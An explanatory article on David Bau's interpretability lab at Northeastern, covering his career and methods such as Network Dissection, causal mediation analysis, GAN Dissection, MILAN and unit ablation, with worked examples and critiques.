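# Northeastern University's interpretability lab from Network Dissection to the National Deep Inference Fabric

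## The group and the ideas its work rests on

The Interpretable Neural Networks Lab, or BauLab, is a research group led by the computer scientist David Bau in the Khoury College of Computer Sciences at Northeastern University in Boston. It studies interpretability, or how a neural network arrives at its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts during training, so no programmer can explain why it carries out one calculation rather than another. Bau (2021), in *PhD Defense*, started from the observation that researchers had mostly tested networks from the outside, without seeing what flaws or insights might lie within.

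Throughout its work, the group has studied what the parts of a trained network represent and what they cause. To learn what a part represents, the group matches it to something a person can name, such as a tree or a city. It tests what the part causes by changing it and observing the output. The group needed methods for both because a part can match a nameable concept without affecting the output.

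### From MIT to Northeastern

Bau worked as a software engineer for about two decades before starting this research. According to his CV, he worked at Microsoft from 1993 to 2000 on the engine of the Internet Explorer browser, and at Google from 2004 to 2015, where he led the creation of the chat service Google Talk and later worked on Image Search. Before his engineering career, he studied mathematics at Harvard and computer science at Cornell, and wrote a textbook on numerical linear algebra with his Cornell advisor, Nick Trefethen.

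In 2015 Bau began a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher. When he announced his first paper there, *Network Dissection*, Bau (2017) said he was motivated by transparency. He argued that people need to keep understanding and controlling the systems they build, and that engineers were already putting networks nobody understood into everyday products.

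In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Bau asked "Do deep neural networks contain concepts?" He began with a proposal he called simplistic, that one neuron might represent one concept. Neuroscientists once held a similar view of the brain, the neuron doctrine, but most now lean towards distributed coding, in which the joint activity of many neurons represents a concept. Bau knew this objection but took up the older idea because experimenters can examine every neuron in an artificial network, which they cannot do in a brain.

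The best-known early results come from MIT, before the Northeastern lab existed. They include Network Dissection (2017), which matches parts of image classifiers to human-labelled concepts; its extension to image generators (2019); and a method for rewriting a generator's rules (2020). After a postdoctoral year in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard, David Bau became an assistant professor at Northeastern in 2022.

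Bau's work on editing facts in a language model spanned his move from MIT to Northeastern. An old home page of his at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, lists the work as "ongoing" and the Northeastern post as still to come. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the resulting paper, lists Bau at Northeastern, and Alex Andonian and Kevin Meng, an undergraduate Bau supervised, at MIT. Since 2024 Bau has also directed the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service with funding from the US National Science Foundation that hosts large models for other researchers' experiments.

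Bau lists eleven doctoral students on his curriculum vitae. The work of five of them comes up most often below. Eric Todd studies how a model represents a task, and Arnab Sen Sharma works on facts, relations and lists. Sheridan Feucht studies how models copy text, Nikhil Prakash studies how they track what characters in a story believe, and Rohit Gandikota works on removing concepts from models. Koyena Pal has studied how much of a model's upcoming text a researcher can predict from a single internal state. Former postdoctoral fellows include Aaron Mueller, now a professor at Boston University, and Samuel Marks, now at the AI company Anthropic.

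Two researchers outside the lab have collaborated with it repeatedly. Byron Wallace, Northeastern's expert on language models in biomedical settings, co-wrote several of the papers on tasks and copying. Yonatan Belinkov, of the Technion in Israel, has worked with Bau since at least 2020, when they organised a course at MIT on the structure of deep networks. Most of the group's later work depends on a causal method that Belinkov helped bring to language models.

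### What a network is made of

A network's **weights** are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its **activations** are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with every new image or sentence. In the thesis, Bau says that activations represent the data in process and weights represent the rules for processing it. In an experiment, changing an activation affects one run of the network, while changing a weight affects every run after it.

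A network arranges its calculations in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as input. During Bau's years at MIT, image networks mostly used convolutional layers, which repeat each small calculation at every position in the image. One such calculation, together with its grid of results, is called a channel, or **unit**. The grid shows where in the image the unit responds. For instance, one unit in a network trained to classify photographs of places responds strongly to people wearing hats, in many poses and settings.

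While a classifier takes in an image and returns a label, the generator in a generative adversarial network, or **GAN**, takes in a list of random numbers (512 in the thesis's example) and returns an image. During training, a second network learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. This training doesn't require human labels. A GAN is also convenient for testing cause and effect, since an experimenter can switch off a few units and see what disappears from the image.

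Most of the Northeastern work concerns language models, and nearly all of these are **transformers**. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector at every layer. The vector for one token at one layer is a **hidden state**. Meng and colleagues write the update for token *i* at layer *l* as a sum:

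*h*(*i*, *l*) = *h*(*i*, *l* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *l*) + *m*(*i*, *l*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, and *a* and *m* are the contributions of the layer's two components.

- The attention component, *a*, moves information between tokens. In models of the GPT type, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Several **attention heads** work side by side in each layer, each with its own pattern of which tokens draw on which.
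- The **MLP layer**, *m* (for multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. A first matrix of weights turns the vector into a longer list of activations, the layer's neurons, and a second matrix turns those back into a vector of the original size. These neurons are the transformer's counterpart to the units of an image network.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Because each component adds its contribution to a running total, an experimenter can replace one contribution and leave the others alone. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in which Meng and colleagues looked for facts, has 48 layers with 25 heads each, which gives an experimenter 1,200 heads to choose from.

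All of this requires access to the model's internals. Someone with only a chat window can study a model's inputs and outputs but cannot read or overwrite its hidden states. The group's experiments on language models therefore almost always use **open-weight models**, whose parameters anyone may download, subject to a licence. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama models.

### Measuring what a part causes

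The group's main tool for the second of its two questions is causal mediation analysis, which comes from statistics. The computer scientist Judea Pearl explained it with a medical example. A drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug has a *direct effect* on the disease and an *indirect effect* through the aspirin, which is called the **mediator**. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models. The input corresponds to the drug, the output to the patient's health, and a neuron or an attention head to the aspirin.

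To illustrate the measurement with invented numbers, suppose a model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the correct next word is "Seattle". The experimenter runs the model three times.

| Run | What the experimenter does | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Leaves the prompt alone | 0.9 |
| Corrupted | Scrambles the words "Space Needle" | 0.1 |
| Restored | Scrambles them again, but copies in one activation from the clean run | 0.5 |

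The *total effect* of the corruption is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The **indirect effect** of the chosen part is the restored probability minus the corrupted one, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Restoring that part recovers half of the lost probability, even though the words "Space Needle" are still unreadable, so some of the information that leads to "Seattle" must pass through that part.

Indirect effects need not add up to the total, so we can't conclude that the other parts account for the remaining 0.4. Two hidden states on the same path, one a layer after the other, may carry the same information. Restoring either one would then give 0.5, and adding their scores would count the same path twice. An indirect effect measures the result of one intervention. Ranking parts by indirect effect is a good guide to where to look next, but it does not divide the total effect among them.

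**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the change. Meng and colleagues searched for facts with a version called causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and restores one hidden state at a time. **Ablation** instead starts from a run that works and knocks out a part by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the group and Belinkov, covers both procedures with one definition of the indirect effect, which is the difference in some measure of the output between a run where the part has its natural value and a run where the experimenter has set it to another.

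The two procedures can still give different results for the same part. Restoring a part's activation tests whether that part is enough to bring back the answer when much else is damaged, while ablating it tests whether the model can answer without it. Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers ablate an attention head, other heads sometimes compensate. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using the part.

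Vig and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "The nurse said that". Their model assigned probabilities of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. That change is the total effect. To find one neuron's share of it, they left "nurse" in the sentence, set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man", and measured the ratio again. To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at the value it had with "nurse".

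They ran a similar test on attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 heads matched the effect of changing all 144. Results like this gave researchers reason to hope that a behaviour might depend on one part of a model, or at least on only a few parts.

Vig and colleagues point out that an experimenter can run the same sentence through a network as many times as needed, under any intervention. In medicine, a doctor never sees how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, and has to compare groups of patients instead.

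### Why a correlation is not enough

A less laborious way to study a network is to look for activations that correlate with a concept. Researchers often do this with a *probing classifier*, a small model trained to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. Vig and colleagues observe that the information may be there by coincidence, and that it can be hard to distinguish what the network has learned from what the probe has learned on its own.

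An activation can correlate perfectly with a concept and still have no effect on the answer. In the invented example, suppose a second activation in the same model is high whenever the text mentions a Seattle landmark and low otherwise. If copying it from the clean run into the corrupted one leaves the probability of "Seattle" at 0.1, its indirect effect on this prompt is zero. Only an intervention can reveal this, because in normal runs that activation rises and falls together with the ones that do affect the answer.

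Bau specifies in the thesis that "cause" here refers to how a neuron's output changes the network's behaviour, not to causes in the outside world. A large indirect effect also leaves the first of the group's two questions open, because it shows that a vector matters to the answer but not what the vector represents. A whole hidden state carries many kinds of information at once.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They compare this to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. One defence is to run a random network as a control, as Vig and colleagues did. On sentences about professions, the total effect was about 112 in the trained small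 GPT-2 and 0.12 in a random one, and the effect was not concentrated in a few heads in the random network. This answers the criticism for their experiment, but not for experiments without such a control. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to go further by testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating the uncertainty.

Mueller and colleagues find a drawback in every choice of which parts of a network to test. Whole layers are few and quick to search, but knowing that a layer matters explains little. Attention heads are also easy to list, but a single head usually has several roles. Directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, often match human concepts better, but there are infinitely many of them, and finding one generally means training something extra on top of the network. Single neurons are small, and an experimenter can test them one by one, though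 each neuron takes at least one run of the model, and many respond to several unrelated things. Bau and his MIT colleagues set out to count how many neurons respond to one recognisable thing.

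## Units that detect human concepts

Counting the units that respond to one recognisable thing requires a rule for when a unit matches a concept. Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT had earlier shown people the image patches that activated a unit most strongly and asked them to write down what the patches had in common. That takes too long for a network with thousands of units in one layer. In Network Dissection, Bau, Zhou and their team automated the process. They treated each unit as outlining one kind of thing in a photograph, and scored how well the outline fitted.

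### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method needs images already labelled to show where things are. The team merged five existing collections into one called Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to object parts, objects and whole scenes, according to the slides for Zhou and Bau's conference talk. The paper also gives 1,197 concepts, though its counts for the separate types add up to 1,376. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

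The procedure for one unit has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the trained network and record the unit's activation at each position of its grid.
2. Find the unit's threshold, the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image, filling the gaps by interpolation, and keep the pixels at or above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's region.
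4. For every concept, divide the number of pixels that the region shares with the concept by the number that belong to either. This is the **intersection over union**, or IoU.
5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a **concept detector** if the score is above 0.04.

If *M*(*x*) is the unit's region in image *x* and *L*(*x*) is the set of pixels with the concept's label, then

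IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

The bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums run over all images that have labels of the concept's type, so one well-matched photograph isn't enough for a unit to count as a detector.

Suppose a unit's region covers 300 pixels, 500 pixels are labelled "car", and the two overlap on 100. The union is 300 + 500 − 100 = 700 pixels, so the IoU is 100/700, or about 0.14. That is more than three times the cut-off and slightly above the 0.13 of a real car detector in the conference slides. Yet two thirds of the unit's region lies outside the cars, and the region covers only a fifth of the car pixels.

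Calling this unit a car detector therefore means only that, of all the concepts in Broden, cars overlap best with the places where the unit is most active, and that the overlap passes a fixed minimum. The unit may also respond to other things and miss many cars. The label is based only on the top 0.5% of the unit's activations.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of this kind of research, calls the 0.04 cut-off "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau's team never justified it. If the unit's region and the concept are the same size, an overlap of about 8% passes. But the method also limits how high a score can go. If the region covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5%, a region entirely inside the concept scores only 0.1. A region placed at random would score no more than about 0.005 on average, an eighth of the cut-off. Passing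 0.04 is therefore good evidence that the unit and the concept are related, but not that they match closely.

A unit can also be better at detecting whether an object is present than at outlining it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a unit whose IoU with aeroplanes was only 0.09. The unit was in VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained to classify types of place from data with no "aeroplane" label. Using the unit's peak activation, the researchers could separate photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

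For that later study, Bau and colleagues kept the top 1% of activations instead of 0.5%, tested 1,825 concepts, and used a computer vision model to outline the concepts instead of relying on Broden's labels, so the counts from 2017 and 2020 are not directly comparable. The outlining model had a mean IoU of only 0.234 on objects, even though it was trained for that task, which makes a score of 0.09 seem more respectable for a unit with no such training.

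### Where detectors appear

Bau and his team checked the labels against people's judgement using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers. They showed raters 15 images for each unit, with the most active patches highlighted. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. These figures cover only units that people had already found interpretable, which were 194 of 256 in the last layer and 57 of 96 in the first.

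*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, sorts those units by type. In the first layer, 36 of the 57 units responded to colours and 2 to objects. In the last layer, 12 of the 194 responded to colours and 114 to objects. In the deeper networks, too, more object and scene detectors appeared in the higher layers.

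The training images also made a difference. The team compared networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, with networks trained on Places, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give these counts for object detectors in the last convolutional layer:

| Network | Training images | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
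|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

For each architecture, training on scenes produced detectors for more kinds of object. The researchers argue that because a scene consists of several objects, recognising them helps a network classify the scene. ResNet, the deepest of these networks, detects the most objects, but its last layer also has 2,048 units, compared with AlexNet's 256. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting different concepts can favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG had the highest ratio.

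In self-supervised training, networks learn without human labels, for example by adding colour to black-and-white photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Such networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and according to the project page by Bau and his co-authors, none came close to the networks trained on human labels. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input. Bau's team suggested that units come to represent whatever concepts the training task requires.

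### The rotation test

Counting the units that detect concepts doesn't show that single units are special. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, each unit is just an arbitrary direction in a space where most directions match some concept. Bau and his team tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places.

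At each position in an image, the layer's 256 units produce 256 numbers. These numbers define a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. The team rotated the axes at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. With only two units, *t* for trees and *c* for cars, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

*u* = (*t* + *c*)/√2 and *v* = (*c* − *t*)/√2

The new unit *u* is active for both trees and cars. The rotation still loses no information, because (*u* − *v*)/√2 gives back *t* and (*u* + *v*)/√2 gives back *c*. So if the next layer first reverses the rotation, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before.

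After the full rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The loss grew with the angle of rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places and one on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both. To check that a network can still learn from the rotated numbers, they froze the lower layers and retrained the top ones from scratch without reversing the rotation. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

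The argument from this test to the claim that single units are meaningful goes as follows:

1. A rotation leaves the layer's information, and the accuracy it allows, unchanged.
2. If most directions matched a human concept, a random rotation would leave the number of detectors about the same.
3. The number fell by 80%.
4. So most directions do not match a human concept, and the units' own axes match one unusually often.
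5. So single units are meaningful.

The argument is strong, at least for the claim that the units' axes are unusual. Rotating a layer provably preserves its information, and the drop is too large and consistent to be the result of one unlucky rotation. The original and rotated layers also went through the same test with the same concepts, so a lenient cut-off can't easily explain the difference.

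The test suggests that single units are meaningful in the sense that researchers learn more by labelling them than by labelling random mixtures of units, but it doesn't show that the network has to represent concepts in single units, because the rotated version was just as accurate. Bau and his team drew the same distinction, and concluded that interpretability is neither a result of accuracy nor a condition for it. They compared units only with random directions, so a direction that someone deliberately searched for might match a concept better than any unit does.

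Training doesn't always align the axes with human concepts. When the team added batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's activations during training, the number of detectors fell significantly, while accuracy went from about 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate as the network learns. If they are right, how much researchers can learn from single units depends partly on an engineering choice that has little to do with what the network has learned.

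### Units with several meanings and concepts without a unit

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one thing. In the GoogLeNet network, Bau and his co-authors found a dog detector that also responds to horses and an aeroplane detector that also responds to white ellipsoids. They describe these as generalisations, which is plausible for dogs and horses because the unit may respond to a broader category that includes both. A later study by the group found a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, which are harder to explain as a single concept. Network Dissection keeps only the highest-scoring label for each unit, so its counts can't show how many detectors also respond to something else.

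The label can also change with the threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe one unit that detects paintings and another that detects horses. When they kept a larger share of each unit's activations, the best match for both became the colour brown. Both labels fit, because each unit responds to brown things in general and most strongly to a particular kind. They chose the tight threshold to find the specific concepts, so the method is more likely to label a unit "horse" than "brown".

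A network may also represent a concept with a group of units, and Zhou and colleagues grant that their method can't identify such groups. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit. Testing one unit at a time can't show whether the network fails to represent the remaining concepts or spreads each of them over many units.

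The results also depend on the list of concepts. A unit that responds to the corner of a room gets no suitable label, because Broden has no such concept. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to count. People described one AlexNet unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the method labeled it a crosswalk detector. The researchers reply that changing the IoU cut-off changes all the counts but keeps the networks in the same order. This supports their comparisons between networks, but not the label of any particular unit.

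### Do selective units matter more?

A different objection is that units with a clear preference may not be the ones that matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one output class. If μ₁ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ₂ is its average for all the others, then

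class selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit that is equally active for every class scores 0, and one that is active for a single class scores 1. The DeepMind researchers then ablated each unit and measured how much worse the network performed.

In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. That negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing the others. Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation makes units less selective, which fits the drop in detectors that Bau's team had seen.

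These results don't directly contradict Network Dissection, because a unit can match a concept without being selective for a class. A unit that detects snow, for example, would be active for ski slopes, glaciers and mountain villages, so it could score low on class selectivity and high on IoU. Morcos and colleagues state that they did not measure selectivity for features of this kind, and that their results may not extend to it.

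In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Bau and colleagues studied which characteristics of a unit predict its contribution to accuracy. Bau and colleagues later ablated single units and reported that those important to many classes match concepts more closely than those important to one class or none. This fits the snow example, since a detector for something common in scenes is useful for many scene classes.

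*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that removing units from a trained network can show only whether the network relies on its selective units now, not whether it had to learn them to perform well. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos therefore penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their finding that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that reducing it made them more robust to natural corruptions of the images. The rotation test had already suggested that networks can also do without the concept detectors that researchers find and use, since the rotated AlexNet lost most of its detectors but none of its accuracy.

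### From labels to sentences

Network Dissection can only label units from a fixed list. Evan Hernandez, Sarah Schwettmann, Bau and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern and Allegheny College introduced MILAN, which generates a short description of each unit instead, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). One of their examples is a unit that responds to grass only when there are animals nearby, which no single word in Broden's list covers.

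MILAN starts from the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions highlighted. The researchers showed such sets to people and asked what the regions had in common. They collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, and trained two models on them. One estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions *E* with the words *d*. The other estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

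log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that would suit almost any unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for this set and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has a probability of 0.06 for this set and 0.001 in general. MILAN would choose "animals" if it used only the first probability. With the second term, "animals" scores about −1.70 and "grass near animals" about −1.43, so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase.

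To test MILAN, the researchers trained it on six of the networks and had it describe units in another. They compared its descriptions with ones people had written, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24. On a ResNet trained on Places, the scores were 0.31 and 0.22. Some of that gap may be because Network Dissection gives one-word labels, while people wrote phrases.

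MILAN did worse when the new units were very different from those in its training data. It scored 0.52 when trained and tested on units from the same image generator, but 0.27 when trained on units from generators and tested on units from classifiers. It called brass instruments noodle dishes, and sometimes gave generic descriptions such as "similar color patterns". It also described the unit for dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes, although a sentence, unlike a single label, can name both. Hernandez and colleagues present these scores as a sanity check on their models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is a reliable tool.

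Later methods have made little progress on this measure. *DeViL* (2023), which also turns visual features into text, used MILAN's training data and reached an average BERTScore of 0.382, against 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for ClipCap, an image-captioning model. DeViL's lead over ClipCap was clearer on other language measures. All these scores, though, measure similarity to what people wrote after seeing the same 15 images. A description can fit those images perfectly and still poorly predict the unit's behaviour on others.

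As a result, testing descriptions has become a research topic of its own. Bau's *Publications* page lists FIND (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for how well interpretability methods describe functions. *CoSy* (2024) covers how to evaluate textual explanations of neurons, and repeats the complaint that Network Dissection is limited to its labelled concepts.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes a single framework, with sanity checks, for evaluating explanations of individual units. It defines a unit much more broadly than Network Dissection did, as any part that yields a single number for an input. This includes a neuron, a channel, a direction in activation space, or a feature that a sparse autoencoder learned to separate mixed activations. A researcher who finds that a neuron has several meanings can therefore look for a direction that has only one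 and test its description the same way.

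## What a unit causes when it is switched off or on

A unit's label describes when the unit is active, but not what would change if it were silent. The difference is especially clear in image generators. Unlike a classifier's unit, which responds to something in a photograph, a generator's unit is active before the image exists, so it can't be detecting anything there. If its activity matches the lamps in the finished images, either it helps produce the lamps or something else drives both. While still at MIT, Bau and his team tested which was true by switching units off and on and looking at the resulting images.

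### Switching units in an image generator

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied Progressive GANs, each trained on one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. It focused mostly on the fourth layer, which has 512 units. The rest of the generator computes the image from that layer's activations alone, so they must contain the information about every tree in the picture. It was unclear whether a small group of units holds that information, so that changing the group changes the trees and little else.

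The team began by matching units to objects. A segmentation network labelled each pixel of the generated images with one of 336 object classes, and the team scored each unit against each class with the IoU measure from Network Dissection. This time, for each pair of unit and class, they chose the threshold that made the unit's activity most informative about the object. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, though the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

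Object detectors are most common in the last convolutional layers of classifiers, but in a generator of living-room images they were most common in the middle, from layers 4 to 7. Units in the generator's later layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

The second stage tests for cause and effect:

1. Choose a set of units and a class of object.
2. Generate an image with those units forced to zero. This is the ablation.
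3. Generate the image again from the same random numbers, with the units forced to a high constant, namely their average activation in places where the object appears. This is the insertion.
4. Segment both images and compare how much of the object each contains.

The **average causal effect** of the set *U* on the class *c* is

δ(*U* → *c*) = E[*s*(image with *U* on)] − E[*s*(image with *U* off)]

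Here *s* is 1 at a pixel that the segmentation network labels as *c* and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over many images and locations. The researchers also divide by the object's usual share of pixels to compare rare objects with common ones. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, 16% with the units on and 4% with them off. The difference is 12 percentage points, and dividing by 10% gives an effect of 1.2.

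The formula compares "on" with "off" and leaves out the untouched image. If the figures were 22% with the units on and 10% with them off, the effect would again be 1.2, even though ablation had removed nothing. Ablation and insertion are therefore worth looking at separately.

Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so the team looked for sets of 20. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try. Instead, the team gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1 that set how far to switch it off or on. They set the initial strengths from the IoU scores, then adjusted them all together to increase the average causal effect, with a penalty for large strengths. They kept the 20 units with the highest strengths.

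### Trees, windows and doors

Ablating more tree units in the church generator left fewer and smaller trees but didn't change the buildings. In their 2020 study of individual units, Bau and colleagues zeroed the 20 units that best matched trees, which removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. Nearly half the tree pixels remained, so other units must also contribute to trees.

When a tree disappeared, the walls and windows behind it came into view. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the later layers filled the gap with a wall only once the tree was gone.

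In conference rooms, ablating 20 units per class removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs got smaller or sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, and in some scenes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, took their place. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects are optional. A conference room nearly always has chairs, so the generator had few training examples without them. They didn't test this against the simpler possibility that chairs depend on more than 20 units.

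To add a door, the team switched on 20 units at a single location in the layer. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, orientation, material and style matched the building. It worked best where there was already a window or bricks. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door.

Since the intervention was identical each time, the difference must come from the surrounding activations. The researchers followed the change through the network and found that it grew until layer 12 and had a larger effect on the final layers near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress a door in the sky. Still, the term "door units" can only mean units that produce a door in a suitable context. An average causal effect hides this dependence on context because it combines large effects on walls with none in the sky.

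### Removing the units behind visible flaws

Some units were most active in images with obvious flaws. To find them, a person looked at the ten images that most activated each unit, out of a sample of 1,000, and picked 20 units in about ten minutes. The team then switched off those units and evaluated the generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images (lower is better).

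| Images | FID | Chosen as more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flaw-causing units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units show that zeroing just any 20 units doesn't improve an image, so the gain depends on which units the person chose. But the team calculated these scores on 10,000 images selected because they strongly activated the flawed units. The scores therefore measure how well ablation repairs bad images, and the gain on an ordinary sample would probably be smaller.

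The team also tried to automate the choice by computing an FID for each unit from the images that activate it most. Half of the 20 worst-scoring units were also on the person's list.

These methods can only examine objects that a generator produces. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for the objects it leaves out. They segmented 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones and compared how many pixels each class covered. A church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. To see how it failed on particular photographs, they searched for the closest image that the generator's later layers could produce, because the whole generator can't draw anything that those layers can't.

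The generator produced believable scenes that omitted the missing objects entirely rather than blurring or distorting them, so someone looking only at its output would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The search could in principle miss a better match, but it reconstructed the generator's own images almost perfectly, so a poor search is unlikely to explain why whole people were missing.

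### How a classifier loses one class

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ablated units in VGG-16, the scene classifier with the aeroplane detector. They zeroed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, one at a time and without retraining. After each ablation, they tested how well the network could distinguish each of its 365 scene classes from all the others. The test gives equal weight to images inside and outside the class, so guessing scores 50%.

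The four units that mattered most for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team then removed whole groups of units:

| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| *Guessing* | *50%* | *0.27%* |

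The ski resort result was typical. When the researchers removed the 20 most important units for each class, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points on average. They ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so the ranking can't reflect chance patterns in the test images.

The small drop in overall accuracy, from 53.3% to 52.6%, shows that the damage was mostly confined to ski resorts. One class in 365 can account for at most 0.27 points of the drop, so other classes must account for at least 0.4 points. The average doesn't show whether that loss was spread across many classes or concentrated in a few similar scenes, such as snowfields.

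The researchers also listed the four most important units for each class and used these lists to find that units important to many classes match human concepts more closely. The choice of concepts may explain part of that link, since people tend to label things that appear in many scenes.

### From an ablation to a function

These results do not prove that a snow unit's function is to pass information about snow to the rest of the network, since that inference can fail in several ways.

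Ablation may put the network in a state it never normally reaches. In many image networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its pattern is absent, so setting one unit to zero is not unusual. But setting 20 or 492 units to zero at once may create a combination that no photograph produces. The damage could then come from the unusual combination rather than the missing information.

The controls make this unlikely for ablation in these two studies. Zeroing 20 random units left the generator's FID almost unchanged, and the classifier could still recognise ski resorts with 492 units at zero. In the 2020 study, the researchers also ran a test without zeroing any units. They altered photographs imperceptibly so that the classifier mislabelled them, and across 1,000 images the units that changed most were the ones that ablation had ranked as important.

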